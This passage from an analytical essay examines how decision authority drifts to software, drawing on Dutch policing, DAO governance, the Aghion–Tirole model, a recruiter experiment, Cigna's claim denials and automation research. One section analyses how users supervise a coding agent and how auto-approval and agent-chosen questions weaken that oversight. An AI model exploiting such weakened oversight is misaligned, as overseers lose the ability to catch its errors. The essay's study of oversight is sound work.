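The article is theoretical, but it exposes a gap in the account of the Dutch agencies. Bovens and Zouridis studied software that followed rules written by people, so the discretion that caseworkers lost passed to the software's designers. When a model derives its rules from data, the designers give up part of that discretion too.

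Murray and colleagues also consider how a routine responds to feedback under each of the four forms. A clerk who uses an assisting tool and notices that a supplier always rounds up its prices can start querying those invoices the same afternoon. If software applies the tolerance automatically, she has to persuade someone to change it.

Baird and Maruping (2021), in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, go further and treat software as a party to delegation, whereas earlier research on information systems (IS) had usually treated it as a passive tool. They argue that newer systems can accept responsibility for tasks with ambiguous requirements, and that systems can delegate to people as well as people to systems. The invoice company's queue looks like an example of a system delegating to a person. The software assigns the clerk invoices it can't settle, and she has no say in which ones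 she receives.

In 2024, *Teaming Up With Intelligent Agents* still described most uses as delegation from people to software, but predicted that future agents would reverse this by delegating tasks to people. *Task delegation from AI to humans* analyses that reversal with principal-agent theory, which economists use to study what happens when one party assigns work to another.

Describing software as delegating to people can mislead, however, because it leaves out the developer. The clerk's queue contains a €4,200 invoice because someone set the tolerance at 2 per cent, and the software passes on that person's decision about what the clerk should work on. The description better fits an AI agent that decides for itself to ask a warehouse worker for a photograph of a delivery, since nobody chose that task in advance. Even then, someone decided that the agent could give instructions to warehouse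 staff.

### Predictive policing in the Netherlands

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes a case at the Dutch police that differs from these accounts, which suggest that a predictive model would give more power to its designers, the managers who use it, or the model itself. One of the three researchers did 31 months of fieldwork, from October 2016 to April 2019, mainly in the intelligence department of a station in a large city. She observed the department's work for 565 hours and conducted 33 formal interviews.

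The police had developed a Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to predict where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes would occur. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, with 47 variables such as the time since the last burglary. The results appeared as coloured squares on a map. Police managers decided where to send officers, but they left using the map to the intelligence officers, back-office staff who had previously looked things up in databases and had little status.

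At first the intelligence officers passed on everything. To compile the weekly list, they had to select a time slot from a menu 168 times. The managers found the lists too long and largely ignored them.

The officers then tried to find out why particular squares turned red. The data scientists who had built CAS gave them a list of variables, but it didn't show which ones had produced a given prediction. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in a place where cars weren't permitted, a data scientist insisted it was a parking area. So the officers looked for explanations in police records and asked patrol officers what they knew. They cut the average list of predictions from 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two, removed predictions that made no sense to them, and added possible suspects. The managers liked the edited version much better and gave the officers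 about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings.

Eventually the officers stopped relying on CAS. They had the local IT desk build a tool in Excel for analysing past crime reports, based their advice on it, and at most used CAS as a check. They presented a single slide with a recommendation and no source. Their head of department told them to keep the choice of tools away from police managers. The managers usually followed the advice.

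The intelligence officers had gained real authority because nobody else could connect the model's output to police work. The managers kept the formal right to deploy patrols, and the data scientists maintained a system that had little influence on the station's decisions. This fits poorly with the view that control passes to designers. But CAS couldn't send out a patrol, whereas the Dutch traffic system could issue a fine by itself. When a prediction has no effect until somebody passes it on, that person can change or withhold it.

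It is unclear whether the officers' judgement improved policing. Burglaries at the station fell by 47 per cent in a year while the officers were interpreting the predictions, and managers largely credited the algorithm. Waardenburg and colleagues point out that criminals may have been moving into cybercrime. The officers compared the times from their own tool with those from CAS and preferred their own because they were easier to explain, which doesn't show that they were more accurate. The managers couldn't compare the two because they didn't know about the substitution.

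The findings may depend on the setting, because the Dutch police kept developers, intelligence officers and managers far apart. But at regional and national meetings the researcher attended, intelligence officers from other stations also concluded that they needed to replace the predictions.

### When a vendor holds the settings

The Dutch police could have bought PredPol, an American product, but chose to build CAS themselves. That way they didn't have to share sensitive data with a supplier, and they could decide which variables to use. They left out data about individuals to prevent profiling. An organisation that buys a finished system usually leaves such choices to the vendor, and it can lose further control after the purchase.

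Updates are one way this happens. Suppose the invoice company rents its matching model and requires three people to approve any change to the 0.95 threshold. The vendor installs a new version that gives slightly higher scores, so 8,900 invoices a month now clear the threshold and are paid without review, up from 8,000. Nobody in the company changed a setting, so nobody asked the three people for approval. The company could keep control over how many invoices are paid without review if its contract required advance notice of updates and let it test the new version on old invoices before switching.

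Hidden parameters can also create policies that the organisation never adopted. If the vendor's model lowers the score of any supplier with less than a year's history, new suppliers wait longer for their money. The company sees only the scores, but it could discover the pattern by submitting pairs of test invoices that differ only in the supplier's history.

A contract can prevent even this if it treats the model as a trade secret and prohibits systematic testing. The company and its auditors can then count late payments to new suppliers but can't establish the cause. Vendors have reasons for secrecy, since publishing the weights would help competitors and would help fraudsters design invoices that pass. But a vendor could give an auditor access under a confidentiality agreement.

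The company can still cancel the contract and switch the system off, but doing so may be expensive. If it dismissed the clerks who used to match invoices, it may have to hire and train replacements before it can pay anyone safely.

Building the software in-house solves only part of the problem. The police data scientists owned all the CAS code and still couldn't easily say why it had made a particular prediction. An organisation can also lose control through shared data. Bovens and Zouridis describe how the student grant agency linked its system to those of other agencies and drew income data from the tax authority. If the tax authority changes how it records income, that may change who gets a grant.

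### Organisations whose rules run as code

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) delegates about as much to software as an organisation can. Its rules are programs on a blockchain, a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers. If its members vote to fund a project, a program can transfer the money without a treasurer who might refuse. In Murray and colleagues' terms, this is an arresting technology, because people write the procedure and software carries it out.

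Members vote with governance tokens, which they can usually buy and sell. Each token counts as one vote, so a person with 10,000 tokens outvotes 9,999 people with one each. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) covers three prominent examples: the lending service Compound, the exchange Uniswap and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS). In these systems, tokens count only after their holder assigns them to a delegate, which may be another account of the same person. At Uniswap, a proposal must pass two informal polls before the binding vote on the blockchain.

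On 1 March 2022, eight of Compound's 1,766 delegates together held a majority of the voting power. At Uniswap, 11 of 5,784 delegates held a majority, and at ENS, 18 of 11,597 did. These figures may understate the concentration, because one person can control several accounts. On average, less than 15 per cent of the tokens in circulation took part in a vote at Compound or Uniswap, so holders of about 7.5 per cent of the tokens could have won a vote. By comparison, shareholders of American companies cast about 70 per cent of their votes.

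However, the largest delegates seldom used their power against everyone else. Fritsch and colleagues compared the delegates who together held at least 90 per cent of the votes with all the others. The two groups disagreed on only six of 84 proposals at Compound and one of ten at Uniswap. Perhaps they wanted the same things, or perhaps proposals the largest delegates disliked failed in the informal polls, which the study didn't cover.

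Later studies found similar concentration in larger samples. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, examined 54 DAOs and had data on delegates for 52. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42 per cent of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held about 98 per cent. Many DAOs set a quorum, the minimum number of votes for a valid decision. In about two-thirds of the DAOs whose delegated votes could reach the quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone. Madhwal and colleagues caution that this doesn't show anyone has captured these organisations.

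*The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) examines the voting power of DAO projects' own contributors. In at least 7.54 per cent of DAOs, contributors held enough votes on average to control decisions, and in 20.41 per cent they had decided at least one proposal by themselves. Token ownership also tended to shift shortly before 1,202 of the 8,116 votes studied. These shifts are consistent with people buying tokens to vote on a particular decision, although ordinary trading might account for some of them.

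Some of this concentration comes from the voting rules. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, read the code of 48 DAOs and identified three well-meant rules that contribute to it:

- Registration can keep tokens in the organisation's own treasury from voting, but it also excludes ordinary holders who never register.
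- Staking makes voters lock up their tokens for a period, so that they care about the long term, but it excludes people who may need to sell.
- Delegation helps busy holders take part, but it gathers their votes in a few hands.

In 32 of the 36 DAOs that required registration, less than half of the eligible tokens were registered. Whoever writes the registration rule therefore influences who can later vote to change it.

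### How people overruled The DAO's code

One of the first such organisations, called The DAO, was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Its program mistakenly sent a member's money out before reducing the member's balance. In June 2016 an attacker used this to request the same money repeatedly within one withdrawal, and moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from taking the money out for about four weeks.

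The blockchain had recorded the transfers correctly, and nothing in The DAO's code allowed its members to cancel them. So Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the software that runs the whole network. It moved the ether into a program from which investors could claim refunds. In July 2016 most of the people who operated the network adopted the new version. A minority refused and continued the old ledger, without the reversal, as Ethereum Classic.

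Opponents argued that investors had agreed to be bound by the code, and that nobody could trust a ledger that a majority might rewrite. Supporters replied that nobody had intended the program to permit the withdrawals and that the attacker was a thief. The code was final only while enough people kept running it. The power to override it lay outside The DAO, with people whose approval its voting rules did not require.

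Many later DAOs have made some of this power explicit. Madhwal and colleagues list emergency authority, such as the power to pause a program, as a recurring layer of DAO governance. This authority lets a DAO respond to an attack without rewriting the ledger, but members have to trust whoever holds it.

### Which powers move, and to whom

The power to decide individual cases moves to software most readily of the five, provided that the output takes effect automatically, as with Dutch traffic fines and DAO payments. If an employee has to pass the output on, as at the Dutch police, that employee may end up making the decision instead.

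Researchers disagree mainly about who gets the power to write the rule. Bovens and Zouridis argue that designers do, while Kellogg and colleagues argue that employers do. Both can be right about a company whose managers understand the design and can order changes. The two accounts conflict when managers can't tell what the designers chose, or when a vendor won't let them inspect the design. Evidence from DAOs supports neither account, because the largest token holders can outvote both the developers and the other members.

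Baird and Maruping treat the software as a party to the delegation, while Kellogg and colleagues treat it as an instrument. "Instrument" better describes the systems discussed here, because people chose the rules or the model's objective and decided how much effect its output would have. That description will be harder to defend for AI agents that set tasks for people.

The power to override the software usually moves further from the people it affects. A Dutch driver could once argue with the officer at the roadside but now has to file an appeal, and The DAO's investors needed most of a worldwide network to agree. Organisations generally keep the right to switch a system off, though dependence on a vendor can make that right hard to use. The Dutch police managers also remained responsible for where patrols went, even after the advice they followed no longer came from the system they credited.

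## Why does authority drift to the software when a person keeps the last word?

The Dutch police managers kept formal authority over patrols, but much of the real authority passed to their intelligence officers. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how this can happen even when nobody is lazy or deceitful. Their model is about people, but it also helps explain why a manager who can overrule software may seldom do so.

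### A model of rubber-stamping

Suppose a finance manager has to settle disputed invoices. She can pay, part-pay, query or reject each one, and the best choice is worth B to her. An assistant also studies the invoices and makes proposals, which she can ignore.

The manager has probability E of working out which choice is best for her. She can raise E by working harder, but the effort lowers her payoff by g(E), and each further increase lowers it by more than the last. The assistant works out the options with probability e and, if he does, proposes the one he likes best. His favourite is also the best choice for the manager with probability α, and is otherwise worth nothing to her.

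If the manager knows the answer, she does what she thinks best, whatever the assistant proposes. If only the assistant knows, she accepts his proposal. This is sensible, because a blind choice of her own could be disastrous, while his proposal is worth αB on average. If neither knows, the invoice stays in the queue and she gains nothing. Her expected gain is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

To decide how hard to work, she compares what she gets when she knows the answer (B) with what she gets on average when she doesn't (eαB). The difference is the benefit of becoming informed. She should keep working until the cost of a little more effort, written g′(E), equals that benefit:

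(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

If B is 100 and the cost of effort is 50E², then g′(E) is 100E and the equation simplifies to E = 1 − αe. The table gives the results for two assistants, with one variation on each.

| Situation | Manager decides | Assistant in effect decides | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average assistant (e = 0.5, α = 0.8) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Average assistant, and checking costs the manager four times as much | 15% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
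| Excellent assistant (e = 0.99, α = 0.95) | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| Excellent assistant, but each bad proposal costs the manager 1,000 | 55% | 44% | Under 1% |

The manager has the same formal authority in every row, but with the excellent assistant she decides only about one in 17 cases herself. Her expected gain, net of effort, rises from 58 to 94. If she stopped checking altogether, she would lose less than a fifth of a point. An efficiency expert would probably tell her to check even less, so it would be odd to call her negligent.

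The second row shows what Aghion and Tirole call overload. A manager with too many duties has less time to study each case, so she approves more proposals she would have rejected if she had understood them. Urgent decisions have the same effect.

The last row drops the original model's assumption that the assistant's favourite option never harms the manager, since a payment to a fake supplier can. If she loses 1,000 on one proposal in 20, an unchecked proposal is worth 45 on average instead of 95, and she should study more than half of the cases. How much authority drifts to the software therefore depends heavily on how much the person checking loses from a mistake. An employee who reviews payments may bear very little of the company's loss.

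### When the assistant is software

In the original model, the assistant has less reason to study the invoices if the manager often overrules him, so his effort, e, falls. Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in the manager's loss of control, because it encourages initiative. This might be a good reason for a head office to leave its divisions alone.

Software's effort doesn't respond to incentives, so overruling it doesn't discourage it. A manager who leaves it alone saves time but gets no extra initiative in return. Checking also doesn't deter software from misbehaving, the way the prospect of an audit might deter a taxpayer. Checking helps only if she corrects the case in front of her or somebody uses her corrections to improve the system.

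The model also assumes that the manager knows α. She may have a fair idea of α for a person, since she can guess that a salesman will favour generous discounts. For software, she has the vendor's claims and her own checks, and she checks less often as the software appears to improve.

Suppose she handles 1,000 invoices a month with software as good as the excellent assistant. She studies about 60 of them and finds about three errors. Then an update reduces α from 0.95 to 0.90. She should now find about six errors a month, but with the old version she would have found six or more in about 8 per cent of months by chance, so one bad month would be only weak evidence that the software had got worse. Meanwhile, the number of bad proposals she approves without studying roughly doubles, from about 47 to 93 a month.

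Aghion and Tirole also consider a case where the assistant acts first and the manager can reverse his action at a cost. She then intervenes only if the mistake costs more than the reversal. Software that pays automatically at five o'clock works this way. If recovering a payment takes €100 of staff time, she will let a €60 overcharge stand even when she notices it. When she reverses payments afterwards instead of approving them beforehand, the software therefore gains authority over every mistake too small to be worth undoing.

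### Why a company might prefer worse software

If people check less as software improves, a company might get better results from somewhat unreliable software. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) explore this possibility in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by changing the roles in Aghion and Tirole's model. In their version, management decides whether an AI or an employee has the final say. The AI learns on management's behalf at no extra cost, and the employee decides how hard to work.

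If the AI has the final say, the employee's work affects the outcome only when the AI finds no answer. The more reliable the AI becomes, the less reason she has to investigate. She works at least as hard when she has the final say, but even then she can fall back on a good AI.

One of their examples is simple enough to work through. Suppose the company's best option is worth 100 to it and the employee's favourite is worth 90. Without AI, she always finds her favourite, and the company gets 90. If the company gives the final say to an AI that finds the best option half the time, the employee halves her effort. In half of all cases, the AI delivers 100. In the other half, she finds her favourite only half the time, and it is worth 90. The company gets an average of 72.5, less than it got without AI. The AI has to be about 89 per cent reliable before the company does better than it did with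 the employee alone.

This result depends on the employee being so diligent that she always finds an answer without AI, and on her effort dropping sharply once she has it. Athey and colleagues also prove that the company always prefers a more reliable AI if her effort responds weakly enough to the AI, or if her aims differ enough from the company's.

"The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence" distinguishes four kinds of AI that a company might choose. A "replacement" AI has the final say and should be as good as possible. An "augmentation" AI advises an employee who has the final say, and improving it also helps. An "unreliable" AI has the final say, but the company deliberately makes it less reliable so that the employee keeps making an effort. An "antagonistic" AI advises an employee in a way she dislikes, which gives her a reason to find a better answer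 herself. The last two are awkward choices for a governance function, because a finance director would have trouble explaining to auditors why the company had a better fraud detector and chose not to use it.

### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less attentive. He hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform and asked each to judge from 44 job applications which applicants had enough mathematical ability for an interview. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

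Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with recommendations from one of three systems, and told those with a system roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice. The results below cover the other 32. They are adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics and exclude 19 people who failed an attention check.

| AI recommendations | How often recruiters followed them | Time per application | Correct decisions |
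|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75 per cent accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85 per cent accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99 per cent accurate | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75 per cent system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent system. Recruiters with the better system spent about as long as those with no AI at all, so it didn't obviously make them less attentive, and the paper's title doesn't quite fit this result. The weaker system seems to have made people more careful than usual.

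The evidence that the weaker system led to better decisions is thin. It led by one percentage point on yes-or-no decisions, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). On Dell'Acqua's ten-point score, which took the recruiters' confidence into account, it led by about 0.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises a more basic objection. The better system was right 85 per cent of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only 74 per cent, so the employer would have done better to dismiss the recruiters and follow the software. Rough arithmetic with the figures in the table suggests that, in 100 applications, the recruiters corrected about eight of the system's 15 mistakes but overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations.

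Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes an effort always gets the right answer, but unaided recruiters in the experiment were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Rubber-stamping does harm when the person could have added something, as a clerk can by phoning a supplier. These recruiters had only a short application to read, and more rubber-stamping would have improved their results.

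Collins also doubts that the result would replicate. The instructions described the better system as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", with similar small changes elsewhere, so the wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the accuracy did. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people work harder when they distrust their software, but much weaker evidence for buying worse software.

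### How people supervise a coding agent

Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked with their software for about an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives evidence from longer use of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. By default, users have to approve each of the agent's actions, but they can switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

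Authority seems to drift to the software as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless actions learns that the agent's proposals are usually good, and approving the next one starts to seem like a waste of time.

However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. In its view, people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, and effective oversight requires only that they be able to intervene when it matters.

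That may well be right, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for it. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, whereas a user with auto-approval has to interrupt. Switching to auto-approval would therefore raise interruptions somewhat even if people paid no more attention than before.

Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, which sounds like supervision. Another 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7 per cent the user had already received enough help, and in another 7 per cent the user wanted to take the next step themselves.

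Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Harder tasks could conceal a decline in supervision. Suppose 10 in 100 turns go wrong for new users, who stop five of them, and 30 in 100 go wrong for experienced users doing harder work, who stop nine. The experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often but catch only 30% of the errors, compared with 50% for new users. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since those who disliked the agent had probably given up by then.

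Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic regards this as a good sign too. Perhaps both trends are good, but then we can't judge from a count of interventions whether supervision is getting better or worse. Comparing how many harmful actions get past new and experienced users would be more informative.

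People were also less involved in harder work. When other companies used Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the records and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

The agent also affects which decisions reach the user. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, most commonly (35 per cent) to offer a choice between approaches. These questions are useful because they alert the user to decisions they might have missed. But a user who relies on them sees only the decisions the agent chooses to ask about, and usually picks from options the agent has drawn up.

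Programming suits this kind of supervision because, as Anthropic points out, people can test software and compare versions before releasing it. A company can't use a test suite to catch a payment to a fake supplier.

### Doctors who signed in batches

Users of Claude Code have to live with the code it writes, but at the American health insurer Cigna, most of the harm from a wrong decision fell on somebody other than the reviewer or the company. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), which compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials.

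Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal records obtained by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through its PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time, and former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files.

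At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or full-time work for 78 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that manual reviews would require many more doctors and be inefficient.

Cigna had little financial reason to pay for careful reviews. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had often been cheaper to pay small claims. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A careful review could easily have cost more than that. Cigna also estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial, so it would hear about few mistakes. It sent its doctors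 a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared these cases.

In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, Cigna would have paid for the effort of checking, while patients got much of the benefit. One patient, himself a doctor, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test after Cigna denied coverage. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. The patient appealed to an outside reviewer, who found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

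Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* adds the company's argument that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment, and that most patients face no additional cost even after a denial.

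If that is correct, the harm to patients was smaller than the number of denials suggests. But it doesn't explain how a doctor could assess a claim in 1.2 seconds. The company declined to answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the figures.

Cigna had designed a process that left the doctors almost nothing to do except sign. "Drift" is too gentle a word for this, since the doctors did not slowly come to trust a good adviser. The software gained little authority of its own, because it applied a list that Cigna had written. The executives who approved the list in effect decided the claims, and the doctors' signatures made those decisions look like individual medical judgements.

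### When the overseer loses the skill

Cigna's doctors presumably knew how to assess a claim and could have done so with more time. For an overseer who has stopped doing the work, more time may not be enough. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and other industrial processes.

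Designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. The operator's skills deteriorate without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Failures also tend to require unusual actions that take more skill than normal.

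Knowledge also fades. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that somebody passed an exam in and never thought about again. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is hard because attention fades when very little happens. Bainbridge argues that it is also logically "an impossible task" when the computer was installed because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator. The operator can't check each decision as it happens, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company also installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how far to trust the operator's opinion of the results.

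The same thing can happen in an office. A clerk who matched every invoice knew that one supplier always rounded up and another never delivered on Mondays. After five years of seeing only the queue, she has forgotten much of this, and her successor never learned it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

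Skill loss also strengthens the drift in Aghion and Tirole's model. If it makes checking twice as hard, the manager with the excellent assistant studies 3 per cent of cases instead of 6. That gives her less practice, so checking becomes harder still. She may keep the formal right to overrule the software but be unable to tell reliably when she should. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

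Some recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the screen. Budzyń et al. (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

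*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the study covered 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 examinations. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be anywhere from small to serious. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

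Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal changes, longer-term trends or a different mix of patients might explain the fall. For example, if doctors began to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, they would find fewer in the remaining patients even if they hadn't lost any skill. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth, so if the effect is real, it may be mainly because they look less carefully.

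The review found no other study with direct evidence of such skill loss, and some research on colonoscopy points the other way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, regards that study's findings as reassuring. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later examinations than those who had trained conventionally. This is evidence against Bainbridge's worry about people who learn a job after it has been automated, although the study included only six endoscopists.

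## What makes human oversight meaningful?

A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths during a colonoscopy is also worse at catching the ones an AI misses, but can still explain the diagnosis to the patient and answer for it. How much the lost skill matters depends on what the doctor is there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers who want a human in the loop rarely specify that person's purpose. Nobody can tell whether the human is helping without knowing what that purpose is.

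### What a human check is for

*Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to use AI in disputes over unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A referee, the official who rules on the dispute, would sign the recommendation or revise it. Nevada aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

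The referee might serve any of several purposes, and five minutes is enough for some of them but not for others.

| Purpose | What the referee has to do | Are five minutes and a signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Find wrong rulings and change them | Only if the errors are obvious |
| Doing justice to the individual case | Notice circumstances that the software ignores | Rarely, because they may be deep in the transcript |
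| Respecting dignity | Treat the claimant as a person, not a set of data | Doubtful, if the referee never hears from the claimant |
| Giving someone to blame | Put a name to the ruling | Yes, though the blame may be unfair |
| Making the system acceptable | Give the claimant reasons | Perhaps, if the claimant doesn't know how little time the referee spent |

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles in all. A person may also take over when a system fails, slow it down, help people use it, or be included simply to preserve a job.

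A design for human oversight can serve one purpose and fail another. A person who is there to correct errors needs the power to change the result, while one who is there to explain decisions has to understand them but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, doesn't need that power. A person who is there only to take the blame needs neither the power nor the understanding. If Nevada hired experts to recheck files in a back office, they might correct many rulings, but claimants would feel no more heard. An official who met with every refused claimant might make the refusals easier to accept without correcting any.

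Making decisions acceptable to people is the purpose of human oversight that an organisation can most easily fake. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a human might therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if the human's explanation is wrong. For example, an official who doesn't know why the software refused a claim can still think of a plausible reason.

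People also defend jobs by arguing that humans catch errors. The Social Science Research Council describes human-in-the-loop laws as a vital protection for workers who may lose their jobs, citing a 2026 Washington state law that requires review by a physician. Such a law may also protect patients, but if physicians sign as fast as Cigna's did, it will protect only the physicians. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to be open about it when they aim to protect jobs, because better software might reduce errors more effectively but eliminate some jobs.

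### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a theory that also applies outside the military. It argues that a person's presence is not enough for meaningful control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to control the attack.

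They build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in trouble outside may recognise a strong reason to help and still be unable to leave the house. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to people and machines acting together, which gives two conditions:

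- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** the system's conduct leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

One can test for tracking by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A benefits model could make a similar mistake. If people with good claims tend to write longer statements, the model might learn to approve long statements. It would do well on past claims and then refuse a deserving person who writes two sentences.

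Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose the law denies benefits to people who resign without good cause, such as dangerous working conditions. A roofer resigns because her employer won't provide safety harnesses, and the agency's software refuses her claim. The software reads only the employer's record that she resigned, so it would have refused her whatever her reason. Tracking fails because the software doesn't take her reason into account, as the law requires. The roofer receives no benefits, but tracing still succeeds and she can find out whom to blame, because the agency's director knows what the software reads, foresees refusals like this one and accepts responsibility for them.

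Suppose the agency buys a model that reads the claimants' statements. It approves the roofer and refuses a colleague who resigned out of boredom, and it would have refused the roofer too if she had resigned for that reason, so this time tracking succeeds. But the vendor's engineers don't know benefits law, the agency's managers don't know the model's limits, and the referee thinks the model only checks that forms are complete. The decision to refuse the colleague is correct, but it can't be traced to anyone who understood how the system reached it. If the model starts misreading translated statements, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which no person is responsible.

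The two conditions overlap more than these examples suggest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. Anyone who demonstrates this for the benefits model will learn much of what tracing requires somebody to know. But that person might be an outside tester who has no responsibility for the refusals.

Neither condition requires a person to look at every claim. Responsibility can lie with an earlier choice, as it does when someone too drunk to drive properly causes a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore argue that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks possible. A vendor contract that prohibits systematic testing prevents these checks.

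The theory does not specify whose reasons count, which may be those of the legislators or designers instead of the operator. People who accept the theory can still disagree about which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that meaningful control does not make a system good. A government that wanted to drive poor people off benefits could fully control a system that did so.

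### What the overseer needs

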